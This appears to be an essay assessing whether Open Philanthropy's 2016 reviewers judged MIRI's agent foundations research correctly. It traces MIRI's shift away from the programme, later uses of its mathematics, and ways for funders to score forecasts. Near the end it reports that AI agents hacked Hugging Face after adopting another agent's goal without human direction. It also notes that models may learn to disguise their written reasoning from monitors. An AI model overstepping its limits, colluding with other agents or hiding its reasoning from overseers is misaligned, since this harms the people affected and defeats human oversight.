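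## Checking later whether the reviewers were right

Every method of choosing research relies on somebody's judgement, and a funder can learn whose judgement to trust only by checking old decisions. Open Philanthropy reviewed MIRI ten years ago, and some of the reviewers' opinions can now be checked.

### The tests that Open Philanthropy set

Open Philanthropy planned to reassess its support for MIRI in 2018 and had named three things that might justify renewing it: a stronger and easier-to-evaluate case for the research's relevance, impressive results from MIRI's new machine learning agenda, or some other new benefit.

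The case for relevance became easier to evaluate because Taylor and Dewey each wrote out a version of it in 2017. But Open Philanthropy did not find it much stronger, and in 2019 and 2020 still saw the pros and cons much as before.

MIRI did not pass the machine learning test either. It announced its machine learning agenda in May 2016 but, by its own account, moved its main effort in 2017 to a new, engineering-heavy set of projects. A MIRI employee has explained that it kept research private by default for fear of speeding up dangerous AI, so outsiders could not judge most of the work. MIRI's leaders could judge it, and in December 2020 Soares wrote that the new push had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

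The phrase "some other new benefit" was so broad that MIRI could hardly fail to provide one. The best candidate came in 2023, five years after the deadline, when Yudkowsky wrote an article for *Time* calling for a worldwide moratorium on large AI training runs and MIRI's chief executive took part in a US Senate forum on AI. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Whether this was a benefit depends on what one thinks of the moratorium. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had counted the way MIRI communicated as a point against the organization.

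None of the tests settled whether the reviewers were right. The reassessment was due midway through the three-year 2017 grant, and Open Philanthropy never published one. Open Philanthropy had made that grant mainly because a reviewer admired logical induction, but in the same year MIRI turned most of its attention to something else, so MIRI's later record is a poor test of what a well-funded agent foundations programme could have done.

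### Lewis's bet

After the 2016 grant, Gregory Lewis bet Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next evaluation of MIRI's research would be no more favourable. The loser would pay a charity of the winner's choice. Lewis lost, presumably because of the 2017 grant, and Shulman sent the money to MIRI. Lewis took the result as a sign that MIRI was doing better than expected.

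The bet between Lewis and Shulman was about a funder's opinion. They could have agreed that MIRI's theorems would never make an AI system safer and still have taken opposite sides. The opinion that settled the bet also rested heavily on one reviewer.

### How MIRI gave up the programme

MIRI kept a small agent foundations team during and after the engineering years. OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 then impressed some of its staff more than expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median guess was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities that year.

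When the team left in June 2024, MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky doubted such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a different focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own restricted funding, but rejected both options. In August, Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not secured any funding.

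A reader who commented on the newsletter from MIRI (2024) found it odd that MIRI would stop sponsoring this research when it wanted governments to halt AI development to buy time for it. Part of the answer may be that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer think people should attempt alignment at their present level of intelligence. They would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter people who result. So the programme's two main sponsors had come to think it was too hard for us as well as too slow, which is more awkward for its defenders than a shortage of time.

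MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) describes an organisation that now runs a daily AI news service, campaigns for a global halt and publishes papers on how governments could enforce one. People there still think well of the old research. The MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. Somebody had asked how MIRI could tell that a project had met its goals and that the goals were worth meeting, but the employee's answer gave no way to measure either.

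### Who has used the mathematics

Other people have taken up some of MIRI's mathematics, though the clearest examples involve results that the outside reviewers in 2016 never saw.

Logical induction was never likely to end up in a product. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm combines trading programs into one "supertrader", adding more of them every day, and looks for prices at which the supertrader makes no trades. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) presented the work more briefly, without most of the proofs. Since then, other theorists have mainly used the result as a reference point.

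Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey meant to recruit mathematicians, brings it in for AI agents that can read each other's code. FairBot is a program that plays a one-off prisoner's dilemma and cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots look stuck, since each needs a proof about the other. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb gets them out:

1. Let φ be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
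2. Arithmetic can prove that if φ has a proof, φ is true, because each program would find the proof and cooperate.
3. Löb showed that whenever arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ", it can prove φ.
4. So a proof of φ exists, and both programs cooperate.

An agent that has to act before it finds a proof must rely on a degree of confidence instead. Levine suggests that a logical inductor's price for "my opponent cooperates" could serve as that degree of confidence, though this is still only a proposal.

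Andrew Critch adapted the FairBot argument to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length. Soares later named Critch's paper as one that might have impressed the reviewers more. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since formalised this kind of cooperation in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Levine also lists the required length of the programs' search as an open problem.

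Soares said the same of the grain of truth paper, which MIRI had submitted but Open Philanthropy decided not to review. That paper used reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the same device. A reflective oracle avoids contradiction by answering some borderline questions at random. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call the reflective oracle a "landmark mathematical construction". Most of them work at Google, and one is Marcus Hutter, who devised AIXI. They use it to describe ideal agents that treat themselves as part of the world they are predicting. When such an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it takes its own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, and cooperates. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary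 Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) and *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) continue the same line of mathematics.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024), which builds on work by Paul Christiano and others, takes a different approach to estimating mathematical quantities that nobody has calculated. A heuristic estimator would work from arguments about the quantity, whereas a logical inductor gives more weight to prediction methods that have done well so far.

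Philosophers also regard the underlying problem as open. In *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) write that there is still no fully satisfying framework for computable probabilities over statements of arithmetic. One standard approach gives every arithmetical truth a probability of 1. Those probabilities can't be defined within arithmetic, because arithmetical truth would then be definable there too, which Alfred Tarski proved impossible. Mercier and colleagues' weaker framework allows probabilities that can be defined within arithmetic, but no computer can calculate them.

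The reviewers may well have been right about *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence*. But those papers were a bad guide to which of MIRI's ideas other people would want, so the choice of papers looks worse now than it did in 2016. The later work does not show that the mathematics makes AI safer. Meulemans and colleagues describe ideal agents that no computer could run, and they mainly study how agents learn to deal with one another.

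The field is still small. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications in *Announcing* for about 35 places at a five-day agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Arb Research lists several neighbouring programmes, including one led by Kosoy, whose draft divided the 2016 reviewers. One current researcher still describes the work as a way of looking for a paradigm (*My research agenda in agent foundations*).

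### The prediction about deep learning

The advisers agreed most strongly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years, that is, by 2036.

Halfway through that period, deep learning has produced agents that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. The advisers were right to take this route seriously. But their claim was conditional, and language models are mostly evidence about whether the condition holds, not about what follows if it does.

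Suppose an adviser in 2016 gave the research a 5 per cent chance of being useful if deep learning got there by 2036 and a 30 per cent chance otherwise, and thought the first future 40 per cent likely. The overall chance was then

0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.30 = 0.20.

If the adviser now thinks that future 90 per cent likely, the figure falls to

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.075.

The adviser has good reason to be less hopeful, but has no evidence that the 5 per cent was right. Soares and Fallenstein thought the same problems would arise for almost any advanced system. Someone who agreed with them would have put 30 per cent in both places, so the rise of deep learning alone would not have changed the answer. MIRI's leaders became pessimistic because they thought time was running out.

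Companies have built very capable language models without a theory of ideal reasoning, so a sceptic can fairly say that the theory looks dispensable. MIRI can reply that it warned about powerful systems whose reasoning nobody understands, and that companies are now building them. *AI in 2025* describes the world's actual strategy as a stack of alignment and control techniques that "everyone admits are individually weak".

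Dewey said that a practical application could change his mind. The closest so far came in 2025, when Peter Bloem reported that first training a model on a task resembling Solomonoff induction, a theory of ideal prediction much older than MIRI, made it better at predicting text. This application made a model more capable but did not fix a safety problem.

### Dewey's alternative

Dewey himself favoured training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He expected this to fit well with ordinary AI research, and it did. Language models learn first from human writing and then partly from human feedback, and many write out their reasoning in words. In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and investigators could afterwards read transcripts of the agents working out how to do it. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reports that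 more capable models have also been more aligned on several measures, such as how well they comply with their developers' specifications, but the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

Developers have since moved away from part of Dewey's plan. He wanted people to approve the steps of a system's reasoning, as opposed to training in which the system learns its own way of making decisions while pursuing a reward. Meulemans and colleagues describe frontier AI as moving beyond imitating human data, towards agents that learn from experience they generate themselves. Levine warns that new models can increasingly reason without writing anything down. Arb Research notes that monitoring written reasoning works only if the text reflects the model's real reasoning and training has not taught the model to disguise it.

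Dewey also hoped that systems would check with people before doing anything unfamiliar or harmful. In the Hugging Face incident, hundreds of agents adopted another AI agent's goal of hacking the site, though no human had set that goal. Dewey's research direction has turned out more practical than MIRI's, but it has not produced the reliable systems he hoped for.

Dewey's guess that earlier systems would give some warning of the need for basic theory has held up better. Levine cites the Hugging Face incident while arguing for exact definitions of an AI's goals and beliefs, which is close to what agent foundations tried to supply. This is only slight support for the guess, because Levine is one mathematician writing a survey to attract other mathematicians.

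### How much ten years without an application should count

Arb Research classifies agent foundations as work for the worst case. If it is useful only when ordinary methods fail, companies still making progress with those methods have no reason to use it, so their neglect is weak evidence against it.

In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair, who works on the subject, defends its lack of experiments. Powerful agents do not exist yet, and Altair thinks present models do not show the phenomenon being studied. Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation in 1936 without running experiments, and physicists developed much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer.

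A critic replying under the post argued that people and current models both behave somewhat like agents and can both be studied, and asked why anyone should trust a theory on the first dangerous AI if it explains nothing about either. The critic added that we remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't, and that computation may be unusually easy to define. Another commenter answered that most experiments lead nowhere too, and that a few ideas like Turing's or Einstein's make up for many failures. The critic replied that those ideas gained acceptance when people tested them.

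The critic is right about that, and the problem is more serious for alignment. Engineers tested Turing's theory in practice when they built computers, and a mistake would only have delayed them. The practical test of a theory for aligning very powerful AI comes when somebody builds a system dangerous enough to need it, so a mistake could do serious harm.

A rough calculation shows how much is at stake in the argument. Start from Dewey's 10 per cent, and assume that a useless programme has a 95 per cent chance of going ten years without a practical application. The rest depends on how often a useful programme would do the same:

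| Chance that a useful programme has no application after ten years | Chance that this one is useful, given that it has none |
|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 1.2% |

Altair's argument belongs near the top of the table and the critic's near the bottom, but a position in the middle seems about right. MIRI hoped to clarify how any advanced system reasons, and some of that clarity should have been useful for understanding today's agents. But agent foundations was MIRI's main focus for only about four years, and very few people have ever worked on it.

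Better evidence may come too late to use. If ordinary methods keep working as AI becomes more capable, the case for agent foundations will weaken slowly, and funders will have lost some money. If those methods fail, the failure may be the first clear sign that the theory was needed. Theorists would then have perhaps a year or two to finish work that ten years had not been enough to complete. Dewey accepted that some failures would give no warning at all.

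### A record worth keeping

It is hard to grade the 2016 advisers because Open Philanthropy did not publish dated forecasts from them. Another funder could ask each reviewer, before it decides on a grant, to put probabilities on questions like these:

| Question for a reviewer in 2016 | Year to check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Will agent foundations still be MIRI's main focus? | 2018 | No |
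| Will researchers at a large AI company publish work that builds on MIRI's mathematics? | 2026 | Yes, at Google |
| Will anyone use HRAD to explain or fix a fault in a real AI system? | 2026 | No clear case |
| Will most of the advisers rate the research higher than they do today? | 2018, 2021 and 2026 | No published answer |

A simple way to score a forecast is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0. Lower scores are better. A sceptic might give 10 per cent to the question about a large AI company and 5 per cent to the one about fixing a fault, while an enthusiast gives 60 and 30 per cent. With a yes on the first question, the sceptic scores 0.81 and the enthusiast 0.16. With a no on the second, the sceptic scores 0.0025 and the enthusiast 0.09. The enthusiast has the better average, but the sceptic was closer on the question that matters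 more for safety. A funder should keep separate scores for uptake and for usefulness, and it needs many more than two questions before the scores are good evidence of anyone's judgement.

Checks after two, five and ten years would suit most grants. The early ones can cover citations, use by people with no tie to the grantee, and whether the researchers solved the problems they named. Citations will need the most care because AI can now help people write papers quickly, so it would help to know what the citing researchers used the result for. A forecast that depends on a condition, such as the advisers' forecast about deep learning, should count only if the condition comes true.

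At each check, the funder can ask the same reviewers for their current opinion and what changed it, and have someone with no stake in the grant settle the factual questions. It should also do this for a sample of the projects it rejected, because otherwise it will never find out about the good research it turned away.
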